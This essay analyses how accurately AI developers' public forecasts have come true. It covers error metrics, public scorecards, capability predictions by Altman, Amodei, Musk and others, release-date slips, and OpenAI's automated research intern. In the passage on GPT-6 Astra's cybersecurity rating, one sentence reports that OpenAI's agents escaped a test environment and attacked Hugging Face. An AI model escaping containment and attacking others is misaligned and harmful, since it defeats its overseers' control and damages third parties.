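Suppose a developer makes four three-month forecasts. Three of the events happen after one month and the fourth takes a year. The errors are −2, −2, −2 and +9 months. Their average of +0.75 makes the developer look slightly optimistic, although three of the four events took only a third of the predicted time. Even if those three had happened immediately, their errors of −3 months each would only have cancelled the one delay. With 36-month forecasts, a single event that came nine months early could have cancelled the same delay.

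The median error in this example is −2 months, and the geometric mean of the ratios is about 0.62. Both correctly show that the developer was mostly cautious. The average error in months reflects the fact that a person who planned around all four dates would have lost more time than they gained, but it is a poor guide to whether the developer is usually cautious or optimistic.

The distortion makes developers' short forecasts look less cautious than they are, so a negative average error in months would still show caution. A few long delays could produce a positive average, so the scorer should also report the median and how many events came early and how many late.

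Ratios have a different problem, which is that short forecasts can reach high values sooner. By December 2026, a three-month forecast from March 2025 could already have a ratio of 7, while a ten-year forecast made on the same day can't have a ratio above 1 until 2035. Short forecasts will therefore account for most of the largest ratios. A fairer comparison would check each forecast once a fixed multiple of its predicted wait has passed. If that multiple is two, the ten-year forecast can't be checked until 2045.

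### Unresolved and repeated statements

Leaving out unresolved predictions hides the most overdue ones. Suppose the deadlines of five predictions have passed. Three have come true, one a month early, one on time and one two months late. The other two are already 6 and 10 months late. The three resolved predictions were late by an average of 0.3 months, but the median for all five is two months late, whatever happens to the other two.

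This works only if the scorer selects predictions by their deadlines, not by whether the events have happened. For larger collections, statisticians have methods that treat the time elapsed in an unresolved case as a minimum wait. Medical researchers use these methods for patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

If a claim's deadline is still in the future, it may be possible to break the claim into steps with earlier deadlines. Anthropic told the US government in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research turned this into predictions that people could check along the way. If one of these turns out wrong, the final prediction is less likely to be right, but it could still come true if progress speeds up.

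A chief executive who gives the same date for AGI in twenty interviews has made something closer to one forecast than to twenty. If the date is wrong, counting every interview makes one person's mistake look like an industry-wide habit. The scorer can avoid this by averaging each speaker's errors within a horizon group before averaging across speakers.

Later comments on an old prediction are claims about its outcome, not new forecasts. Amodei's remarks of September and October 2025 were of this kind, and he had an obvious interest in having been right. In 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, plus or minus "a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast several years ahead, but almost any error in a forecast of three to six months would fall within it.

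### Public scorecards

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published an analysis of 95 predicted dates for human-level AI. Most of those dates were still in the future, so they couldn't measure how far off most of the predictions were. Instead they compared groups of predictions, and concluded that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from non-experts' predictions or from predictions that had already failed.

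AI Impacts warns that errors in the analysis cast doubt on the comparison between experts and non-experts. It also found that older and newer predictions had fairly similar distributions, with weak signs that people tend to put human-level AI about 20 years away. If people always say 20 years, their predicted date gets a year later every year, which suggests that they aren't learning much from events. Over the past five years, however, forecasts of AGI have moved much closer.

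Recent scorecards grade predictions with nearer deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had logged 12 of the "loudest" public predictions by August 2026. Of the five that had been resolved, one was right and four were wrong, including Amodei's prediction about code. This 20 percent success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because loud predictions tend to be extreme and people remember the ones that failed.

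The website also set its scoring rules for some predictions after their deadlines had passed. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but the website created its entry for this prediction in June 2026, about five years after the deadline. It grades the prediction by whether demand for radiologists fell, and marks it as a miss because their number grew by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. Hinton may well have been wrong, but software could outperform radiologists at reading scans while hospitals kept hiring them.

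The ledger's one hit is a bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took the optimistic side, had publicly said only that the chance was "at least 16%". He may have thought that AI would more likely than not miss the goal, yet he gets the same credit as someone who was certain it would succeed.

A more serious flaw for testing horizon bias is that grading by hits and misses can detect too much optimism but not too much caution. If a developer says something will happen by 2030 and it happens in 2026, the prediction counts as a hit. Only events that come later than predicted count as misses.

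The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a better method. It publishes about ten predictions a year, never changes the wording, and grades them a year later with reasons. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The grades may be generous because the report is grading its own predictions, but readers can check the reasoning.

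They found that their misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2024, but someone later did spend that much. Recording when that happened would have turned the miss into a signed error. But all the predictions look roughly one year ahead, so even a complete set of errors couldn't show whether bias changes with the length of the forecast.

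jessicata is candid about using a convenience sample. Of the 11 graded predictions about 2025, eight expected too much from AI, one expected too little, one was partly right and one was correct. The correct one came from the sceptic Gary Marcus, who had predicted that AI would fail most of a set of tasks. jessicata notes that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect striking progress, which could explain much of the imbalance.

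The same list contains dozens of predictions for 2026 and later, which jessicata recorded before the outcomes were known. Someone scoring those predictions can't choose them because they famously failed, though the list still overrepresents people who said something quotable.

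## Have AI developers' predictions about capabilities come true?

Public scorecards are of limited use for judging AI developers because most of the predictions in them come from other people. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded in a yearly review, only two came from leaders of frontier developers. One was Amodei's prediction about code. In the other, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. jessicata graded that prediction mostly false.

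The table below covers more of these leaders, a few of their researchers, and the companies themselves. Each of the fifteen statements gives an event and at least a rough date. Most are well-known predictions from interviews, company posts and a government filing, and some were included because they turned out too cautious. The statements were chosen when many of their outcomes were already known, so the proportion of optimistic to cautious ones is not informative. The selection effect that jessicata warned about also applies here. The table is better evidence of how large the errors were and which kinds of claim went wrong.

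This section groups the predictions by the time between the statement and its deadline. If a speaker gave a range of dates, the deadline is the end of that range.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Under one year* | | | |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | End of 2025 | Partly true, mainly in programming |
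| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Too optimistic, probably by 9 to 12 months for merged code at Anthropic |
| Julian Schrittwieser (Anthropic), September 2025 | Models will be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Probably about right |
| *One to three years* | | | |
| Amodei, August 2023 | In an hour's conversation, a model could seem like a well-educated person within two or three years | August 2026 | True |
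| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | End of 2025 | Too optimistic, by at least 11 months |
| Amodei, early 2025 | AI will quite likely be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two to three years | Early 2028 | Open |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 | About March 2027 | Open, partly met |
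| Mark Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI will write most of the code for some of Meta's AI work in 12 to 18 months | October 2026 | Probably true |
| Musk, mid-2025 | Digital superintelligence may arrive in 2025, and if not, in 2026 "for sure" | End of 2026 | Disputed |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI will be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 | End of 2026 | Far too cautious in mathematics |
| *More than three years* | | | |
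| Shane Legg (Google DeepMind), since 2011 | AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028 | End of 2028 | Open |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI will probably arrive during Trump's presidential term | January 2029 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), 2025 | AI will invent hypotheses as deep as Riemann's or Einstein's in three to five years | 2030 | Open |
| Sholto Douglas (Anthropic), 2025 | Models will be able to automate any white-collar job by 2027 or 2028 | End of 2028 | Open |
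| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI will make "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond | End of 2028 | Too cautious in mathematics, by at least 19 months |

### Agents and code

Altman's prediction about AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, came true in programming, but only just in time. *10 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”*, by the independent programmer Willison, describes November 2025 as the month when new models from Anthropic and OpenAI made coding agents noticeably more useful.

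Agents did much less in the rest of the office. In the autumn of 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman how far OpenAI was from having internal agents that would settle most everyday work among themselves and consult people only when necessary. Altman's answer, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, began "Very far". His January prediction was about agents at work in companies, so the right test is what companies had built, though OpenAI's models may have been able to do more than the company had built with them. He had also said only that agents "may" join the workforce, so almost no outcome could prove the prediction wrong.

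Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for eight hours by the middle of 2026. By early September OpenAI's research intern could do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Models had probably passed eight hours some time before that, so Schrittwieser was about right or slightly cautious. (His wording leaves open whether he meant eight hours of the model's time or a task that takes a person eight hours. A model can finish the second kind much faster.)

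Zuckerberg and Amodei made similar predictions about code within two months of each other, and Zuckerberg's has done better because he predicted less and allowed more time. He guessed that AI would write most of the code for certain projects at Meta within 12 to 18 months, not counting autocomplete. The best evidence is Redwood Research's estimate that AI wrote about half of the merged code at Anthropic, a rival of Meta, in October 2025, six months after Zuckerberg spoke. If Meta was no more than a year behind Anthropic, he was right.

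### Smarter than any human

Musk made his 2024 prediction in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a large investor in Musk's company Tesla. Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). When asked about AGI, he defined it as AI smarter than the smartest human and said it would arrive "probably next year, within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024).

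"Smarter than any one human" has no agreed test, and jessicata notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to grade. A model can do better mathematics than any living person and still make mistakes that an ordinary office worker wouldn't. The AI researcher and sceptic Marcus (2026) wrote in September, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that machines still struggled with a great many things that smart people can do, such as not making things up and writing a prize-worthy novel.

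On 22 November 2026 Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. Walla's *הסופר-אינטליגנציה כבר כאן* (2026) connects his announcement with the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. If he is right, superintelligence arrived about 11 months later than he predicted in 2024 and five weeks before the deadline he gave in mid-2025. If he is wrong, that 11-month delay is still growing. Either way, superintelligence took at least one and a half times as long as he predicted in 2024.

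Musk is not a reliable judge of his own forecasts. On 31 August he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that in September he expected AI to be ahead of people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. Two months later he called superintelligence "unequivocal". That same day he wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed safety improvement in Tesla's driving software, according to a news item that the forum user srmanuel reposted in *Welcome to the Singularity* (2026).

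In August 2023, Amodei made a more modest prediction, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model could seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. By November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, as having gone "whooshing by". OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and most Turing test conversations are shorter than an hour, but by August 2026 the prediction was not in serious doubt. It concerned only conversation, though, and doing a well-educated person's job is much harder.

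### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic (2025) sent the US government its recommendations for a national AI plan. In its public summary, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and attributed this to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei had given 2026 only as a possible early date, but in the submission it became roughly the expected one, an example of how emphasis can bias a forecast.

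Anthropic listed four properties that powerful AI would have. In early December 2026, with about four months of the window left, they stand as follows:

1. *Intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.* AI has met this in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A commenter on jessicata's list reads Anthropic as promising only the tasks that a laureate could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, since discoveries worth a Nobel Prize take years. The proofs of 2026 go well beyond that weaker reading. Biology and engineering have had no comparable run of results, so "most disciplines" is still unproven.
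2. *The ability to use every interface available to a person doing digital work.* Agents can operate browsers and ordinary software, and OpenAI was already selling one that used a browser before Anthropic wrote this. "Every" is a high bar, and Musk's forecast in August, which put superhuman digital work at the end of 2027, implies that he thought AI hadn't cleared it.
3. *The ability to work through complex tasks autonomously for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed.* OpenAI's research intern meets this for several days' worth of human work. In 2026 dozens of Anthropic's agents also spent 11 days writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. This is largely met, unless "autonomously" rules out a researcher in charge.
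4. *The ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.* Chemists at Carnegie Mellon University had GPT-4 running experiments on automated equipment in 2023, so a weak version was true before Anthropic made the prediction. A strong version, in which AI could run most laboratories or factories that have digital controls, would need much more evidence.

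The full prediction requires all four, presumably in the same system. If shortfalls in biology and the physical world delay it past March 2027, a strict scorer will count it as a miss, and a list of hits and misses would treat it the same as a prediction that had failed completely, even though AI had gone further in mathematics than Anthropic's definition required.

### Discoveries that came early

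OpenAI made the largest error on the cautious side. On 6 November 2025 it wrote that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, though it said it could be wrong.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in the same field (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). By the end of that month Altman was discussing internal work that had solved problems such as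 Navier–Stokes, about the motion of fluids (Cheeky Pint, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, 2026).

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the same month.

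These discoveries were clearly more than very small. OpenAI had allowed about 26 months, until the start of 2028, for a more significant discovery. If the May result counts as one, it took six or seven months.

OpenAI's second sentence placed larger discoveries later, but one came in the year when OpenAI expected only very small ones. OpenAI could argue that its first sentence was still literally true, because a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can surely make very small discoveries too. A scorer who counts only hits and misses would have to accept this.

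A better defence is that OpenAI was writing about knowledge in general, not just mathematics. Mathematics is unusual because a model can test and revise an argument without waiting for an experiment. In medicine or materials science, a "very small discovery" in 2026 might have been a fair forecast. The evidence for excessive caution therefore comes from one field, although that field includes some of the hardest problems set for AI.

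OpenAI's reasons are less clear. In the same post, it argued that models of roughly current ability should face minimal extra regulation, and a modest forecast for the next year would support that argument. But it also said that AI systems seemed about 80 percent of the way to an AI researcher and called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic. A company trying to make its models look harmless would probably have left those statements out. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI, like almost everybody else, didn't foresee how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

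Outsiders had made bolder predictions. One in jessicata's list gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. (The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.) jessicata correctly graded the prediction as false, but within 11 months of the deadline, AI had helped to solve one of the problems. For planning, this failed prediction was far more useful than OpenAI's cautious one.

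Hassabis's prediction remains open because all of the results above settle questions that people had already asked. As a benchmark for AGI, he proposed an AI that could invent hypotheses, such as "a new Riemann hypothesis", and he expressly distinguished this from proving existing ones.

### Do the deadlines keep moving?

A common complaint about AGI predictions is that AGI always stays the same number of years away. To check this, a scorer can take two predictions of the same event by the same person and divide the change in the predicted date by the time between the predictions. A result of 0 means the predicted date did not change. A result of 1 means it moved one year later for every year that passed, so the event got no closer. A negative result means the predicted date moved earlier.

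| Speaker and event | First statement | Later statement | Years between them | Years the date moved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 50 percent chance of AGI | 2011: by 2028 | 2025: by 2028 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Musk, AI smarter than any human, best guess | April 2024: end of 2025 | January 2026: end of 2026 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Musk, AI smarter than any human, latest date | April 2024: April 2026 | January 2026: end of 2027 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
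| Musk, AI ahead of all humans combined | April 2024: in five years | January 2026: in five years | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and "no later than next year", according to NDTV. He predicted that AI would be smarter than all of humanity collectively in 2030 or 2031, "call it 5 years from now". In 2024 he had also given a five-year forecast, but it was for AI's total computing power to exceed that of all humans.

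Marcus compares Musk's predictions of April 2024 and 31 August 2026 and concludes that Musk simply pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. The predicted date moved two years in the 2.4 years between the predictions, or about 0.8 years per year. The predicted events are not quite the same, since the later prediction leaves out physical work but requires AI to be superhuman at everything else. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk $1 million both times and got no reply.

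The starting point also matters a great deal. In 2023 Musk expected AGI by 2029, according to Cheddar. His date moved three or four years earlier before it began to slip. Someone who compared only his statements from 2023 and August 2026 would see a date one or two years earlier, and might conclude that he had been too cautious.

#### What an honest forecaster's date would do

An honest forecaster's predicted date can slip by a year every year, even if her estimate of the yearly odds never changes. Suppose she thinks an event has a 20 percent chance of happening in any given year, however long people have already waited. The median wait is then always about three years, so her predicted date moves back by a year for every year that passes without the event.

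Musk can't easily use this defence. In 2024, he based his guess on AI hardware growing at least tenfold every year, along with many advances in software. A trend like that should reach a given level at a particular time, so if the date keeps moving, either the trend slowed or he misjudged how far it had to go.

Without new evidence, Legg's 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028 should have fallen as years passed without AGI. Suppose that in 2011 he had put a 20 percent chance on AGI by the end of 2024, 30 percent on 2025 to 2028 and 50 percent on later years. (These numbers are invented, apart from the total of 50 percent by 2028.) Since AGI had not arrived by the end of 2024, the chance of AGI by 2028 should have fallen to 30 out of the remaining 80, or 37.5 percent. To stay at 50 percent, he needed evidence since 2011 that AI was progressing faster than he had expected. The boom in language models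 might well be such evidence, but he may also have liked having a consistent record. He noted in 2025 that his forecast now meant a 50 percent chance in the next three years.

Amodei's forecasts show how the test can mislead. In August 2023 he spoke of two or three years until a model could converse like an educated person, and in early 2025 he spoke of two to three years until one was better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. These are different capabilities, so he did not postpone either forecast, and the first came true roughly on schedule. Comparing only the time spans makes the rate look like exactly 1, which critics have found suspicious. A critic could fairly complain that journalists and listeners heard both statements as predictions of human-level AI.

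The test doesn't work for Altman because his predictions with timeframes are about different things and could both be true. He said in 2024 that superintelligence was "a few thousand days" away, and he also expected AGI during the presidential term that began in 2025.

### Altman on the economy

Altman has conceded that he was wrong about how quickly AI would disrupt business, which was a prediction about AI's effects rather than its capabilities. In an interview that the podcaster David Senra released on 23 August 2026, Altman said that after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he had expected "much more disruption" very soon, with the software business "up for grabs right away" (quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, 2026). Instead, people kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way.

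Sam Altman blamed the economy's inertia and concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He also blamed his own industry, which he thought had all the technology it needed but hadn't yet found the product that would change how people use computers. The Next Web notes that he didn't say which of OpenAI's forecasts he now considered wrong, or by how much.

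Altman was recalling a private expectation, not a dated public prediction, so nobody can score it properly. It is still useful evidence because people seldom volunteer that they were wrong about their own industry. If "right away" meant within a year, he was at least two years too optimistic. This fits the distinction Sarma and colleagues draw between when a capability exists and when it measurably affects society. OpenAI was too cautious about what its models would soon be able to prove, but Altman expected them to change business sooner than they did.

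The concession may also have suited Altman. He called the slow pace good because it would smooth the transition, which is reassuring to people who fear for their jobs. In May he had already said that AI was unlikely to cause a global "jobs apocalypse", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). But OpenAI had filed confidentially for a public offering in June, and a company about to sell shares would not normally choose to emphasize slow adoption.

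### Near and distant predictions compared

None of the three predictions for less than a year ahead was clearly too cautious, and the one with the clearest error, Amodei's, was too optimistic. The hypothesis predicts the opposite for short horizons. However, all three are about AI in general or what models will be able to do, rather than products about to be released, where a developer's incentive to be cautious should be strongest.

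Some predictions for one to three years ahead were too optimistic, and others were too cautious. Musk was almost a year too optimistic, and OpenAI was much too cautious. Amodei's 2023 prediction was right, and Zuckerberg's probably was too. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes roughly this mixture, saying that company leaders have historically been too optimistic but have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

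Of the five predictions for more than three years ahead, only OpenAI's about significant discoveries has a result, because the discoveries came early. All five deadlines are still in the future, so none of these predictions can be shown to have been too optimistic yet. The first deadlines to pass will be those for Legg, Douglas and Altman, between the end of December 2028 and 20 January 2029.

So far, the errors seem to depend more on the subject than on the forecast horizon. Mathematical discoveries came earlier than predicted, AI-written code came somewhat later than predicted, and economic disruption came later still. An agent can join the workforce only if an employer reorganises work around it, while a proof only has to be checked. If developers' distant predictions are more often about the economy and their near ones about tests and proofs, this difference alone could look like horizon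 bias. A fair test would compare near and distant predictions about the same subject, but fifteen statements are too few for that.

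## Are developers cautious about releases and near-term targets?

Besides predicting AI progress in general, developers predict how good their next model will be, when it will come out, and whether they will meet their own goals. They tend to be optimistic in some of these predictions and cautious in others.

### Talking the next model down, or up

In January 2023 a popular chart on social media showed OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 with 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. Altman called the chart "complete bullshit" in an interview with the newsletter StrictlyVC, and said that people were "begging to be disappointed and they will be". OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August, so he knew the model well.

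GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and disappointed few people. From that spring until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it a year later, versions of GPT-4 led Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Altman had said nothing false, since he had complained that people expected AGI, and GPT-4 was not AGI. But he had corrected only the people who expected too much, as managers are said to do with analysts.

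His January 2025 post asking followers to cut their expectations "100x" worked in a similar way. Within two weeks OpenAI released o3-mini, a new reasoning model, and deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI reported that deep research scored 26.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with about 9 percent for its earlier o1 model. Altman had helped create those expectations by writing that month that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

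Before GPT-5's release, Sam Altman mostly raised expectations. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that the model had answered a question he couldn't, and that he "felt useless relative to the AI". The day before the launch in August, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in *Star Wars*. At the launch he compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any subject.

Independent testers found GPT-5 to be a good model but not a large advance. METR estimated that it had a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3, released four months earlier. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, GPT-5 scored about 10 percent and xAI's Grok 4 about 16 percent. Many users preferred the model that GPT-5 replaced, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had "totally screwed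 up some things on the rollout".

Competition may explain the change. OpenAI had no close rival in early 2023, but by the summer of 2025 several companies had models about as good, so it stood to lose more customers. Altman may also have been more impressed by GPT-5 than its users were. Still, he had warned in July that GPT-5 would lack the mathematical ability of OpenAI's medal-winning experimental model.

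Some of the boldest claims developers made before releases in 2026 held up. After a leak in March revealed that Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Mythos, the company told Fortune that the model was "a step change" in performance. The UK government's AI Security Institute then tested a preview version on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This supports Anthropic's claim for hacking, though not necessarily for other tasks.

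OpenAI's staff also made strong claims about their models that year. Before the company released GPT-6, the senior researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose its latest model, GPT-5.6, over a human research intern for most tasks. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI then rated GPT-6 Astra as a "critical" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to get that rating. The rating advertises the model's power, but it also invites regulation. It is hard to dismiss as marketing, because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

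A developer can also cancel a launch that might disappoint, whereas company managers have to report a bad quarter. Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and that Altman described it as a little worse on a few of the company's evaluations. Released models will therefore match their advance claims more often than models would if developers released everything.

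### Release dates tend to slip

The table compares the first reasonably clear date given publicly for each of twelve products with what happened. A product released within the promised period counts as on time. "A couple of weeks" means two weeks, "a few months" means three months, and "early summer" means by the end of June.

| Product | Date of statement | Promised for | Released | Signed error in months |
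|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | Early 2024 | 8 February 2024 | 0 |
| New voice mode, first users (OpenAI) | May 2024 | "Coming weeks", later given as late June | 30 July 2024 | +1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Opus (Anthropic) | June 2024 | By the end of 2024 | Never | No release |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | July 2024 | August 2024 | 13 August 2024 | 0 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | July 2024 | End of 2024 | 17 February 2025 | +1.6 |
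| o3-mini (OpenAI) | December 2024 | End of January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 0 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | A couple of weeks | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | A few months | 7 August 2025 | +1.1 |
| Open-weight model (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Early summer 2025 | 5 August 2025 | +1.2 |
| Grok 3.5 (xAI) | April 2025 | The following week | Never | No release |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | June 2025 | Just after 4 July | 9 July 2025 | 0 |
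| Grok 5 (xAI) | August 2025 | End of 2025 | Not by the end of March 2026 | At least +3 |

(An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run. xAI skipped Grok 3.5 and went straight to Grok 4, and Anthropic's next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.)

The median slip is about one month. The three products without a release date don't affect it, because their slips are above the median however long they turn out to be. If "a few months" is read as four months instead of three, GPT-5 was three days late and the median falls to about half a month.

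A one-month delay is short for an engineering project but long compared with the promised waits. GPT-5, the voice mode, the open-weight model and Grok 3 took about 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as promised. Delays are easier to remember than punctual launches, so a complete list would probably contain more products that came out on time.

None of the twelve products arrived more than a couple of days early. This is weaker evidence against caution than it seems, because a cautious company that finishes early can wait for the promised date, or use the time for more testing, and still release on time. But seven of the products were late, and some slipped when the release was supposedly days away. In July 2025 Altman said OpenAI had planned to release its open-weight model the following week but needed more time for safety tests. The model came out about three weeks later than planned. Musk's promise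 of Grok 3.5 was also made about a week before the expected release.

Developers may instead be cautious by not giving dates at all. They often release a model without having announced a date, and a table of promises can't include those launches.

#### Can a missed date be deliberate?

Software is late so often that the industry has a word, vaporware, for products that companies announce long before they can deliver them. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao asked whether some of this lateness is intentional. They modelled an established company that announces an early date to keep a rival from developing a competing product. The bluff can work because the rival can't see how far along the product is.

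Suppose the rival would have to spend $10 million on development. It would earn $25 million if the established company's product is far off, but only $5 million if the product is about to appear. (The numbers are invented.) If the rival thinks the announcement has probability *p* of being true, its expected profit in millions is

5*p* + 25(1 − *p*) − 10 = 15 − 20*p*

The rival stays out if *p* is above 0.75, so the bluff works only for a company with a fairly good record. Each missed date lowers *p* for the next announcement.

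Bayus and colleagues compared their model with announcements from the software industry and concluded that some companies seemed to use vaporware to deter competitors. Their test relied on patterns across many products because a single late product looks the same whether its maker was bluffing or underestimated the work.

When AI developers announce products before release, they are more plausibly trying to stop customers from switching than to drive rivals out of the market, since Google will not stop building models because Musk announces one. Within days of GPT-5's launch, Musk promised Grok 5, and OpenAI demonstrated its voice mode the day before Google's annual developer conference. Constellation Research's *The private preview plague* similarly describes software vendors in 2026 announcing AI products months before general release to stay in the news during a rival's conference.

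Still, most of the delays in the table have innocent explanations. OpenAI said it delayed the voice mode partly to make it better at refusing certain content, and that it held back the open-weight model for safety testing. One could test for deliberate lateness by comparing dates announced around a rival's launch with dates announced at quieter times, but twelve products are too few.

### The automated research intern

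OpenAI's best-known self-imposed deadline has a better record. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Ammon News, 2026), a reprint of an Engadget report. OpenAI completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation the same day, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (Bellan, 2025). The conversion made it easier to raise money, so the company had a reason to sound ambitious.

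The next day Altman posted a summary, which Kellogg (2025) copied in *automated research*. Altman called both systems "internal goals" and wrote that the company might totally fail. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had the intern. At the company's developer conference later that month, Altman said, in Constantin's paraphrase, that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would reach the goal within 12 months.

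So a "plausible" goal became a prediction after it came true. If OpenAI had missed the deadline, Altman could have pointed to his warning about failure. An outsider can't fairly compare the company's successes with its failures if the successes count as predictions and the failures as ambitious goals.

#### A changing definition

OpenAI's description of the intern also changed. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Pachocki, said the near-term aim was an intern that could handle complete packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. By March 2026 he described a system to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days", in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026).

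The definition OpenAI used in September still includes tasks that take a few days but no longer mentions proposing experiments. It covers only "well-defined" tasks done "under human direction", which makes it easier to satisfy. It also sets no success rate, so under a literal reading, an agent that completed a handful of the longer tasks with help would qualify.

OpenAI may have been clarifying a vague target rather than making it easier, and human interns work under direction too. But someone writing scoring criteria in October 2025 would probably have required the intern to propose experiments.

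#### What OpenAI measured

Most of the figures OpenAI published with its announcement concern how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Together, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked.

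Kahn describes the 3.1 figure as days of "research output", but it measures how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds a full workday to the total.

The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a lot. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding office hours to work on other improvements. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with these numbers.

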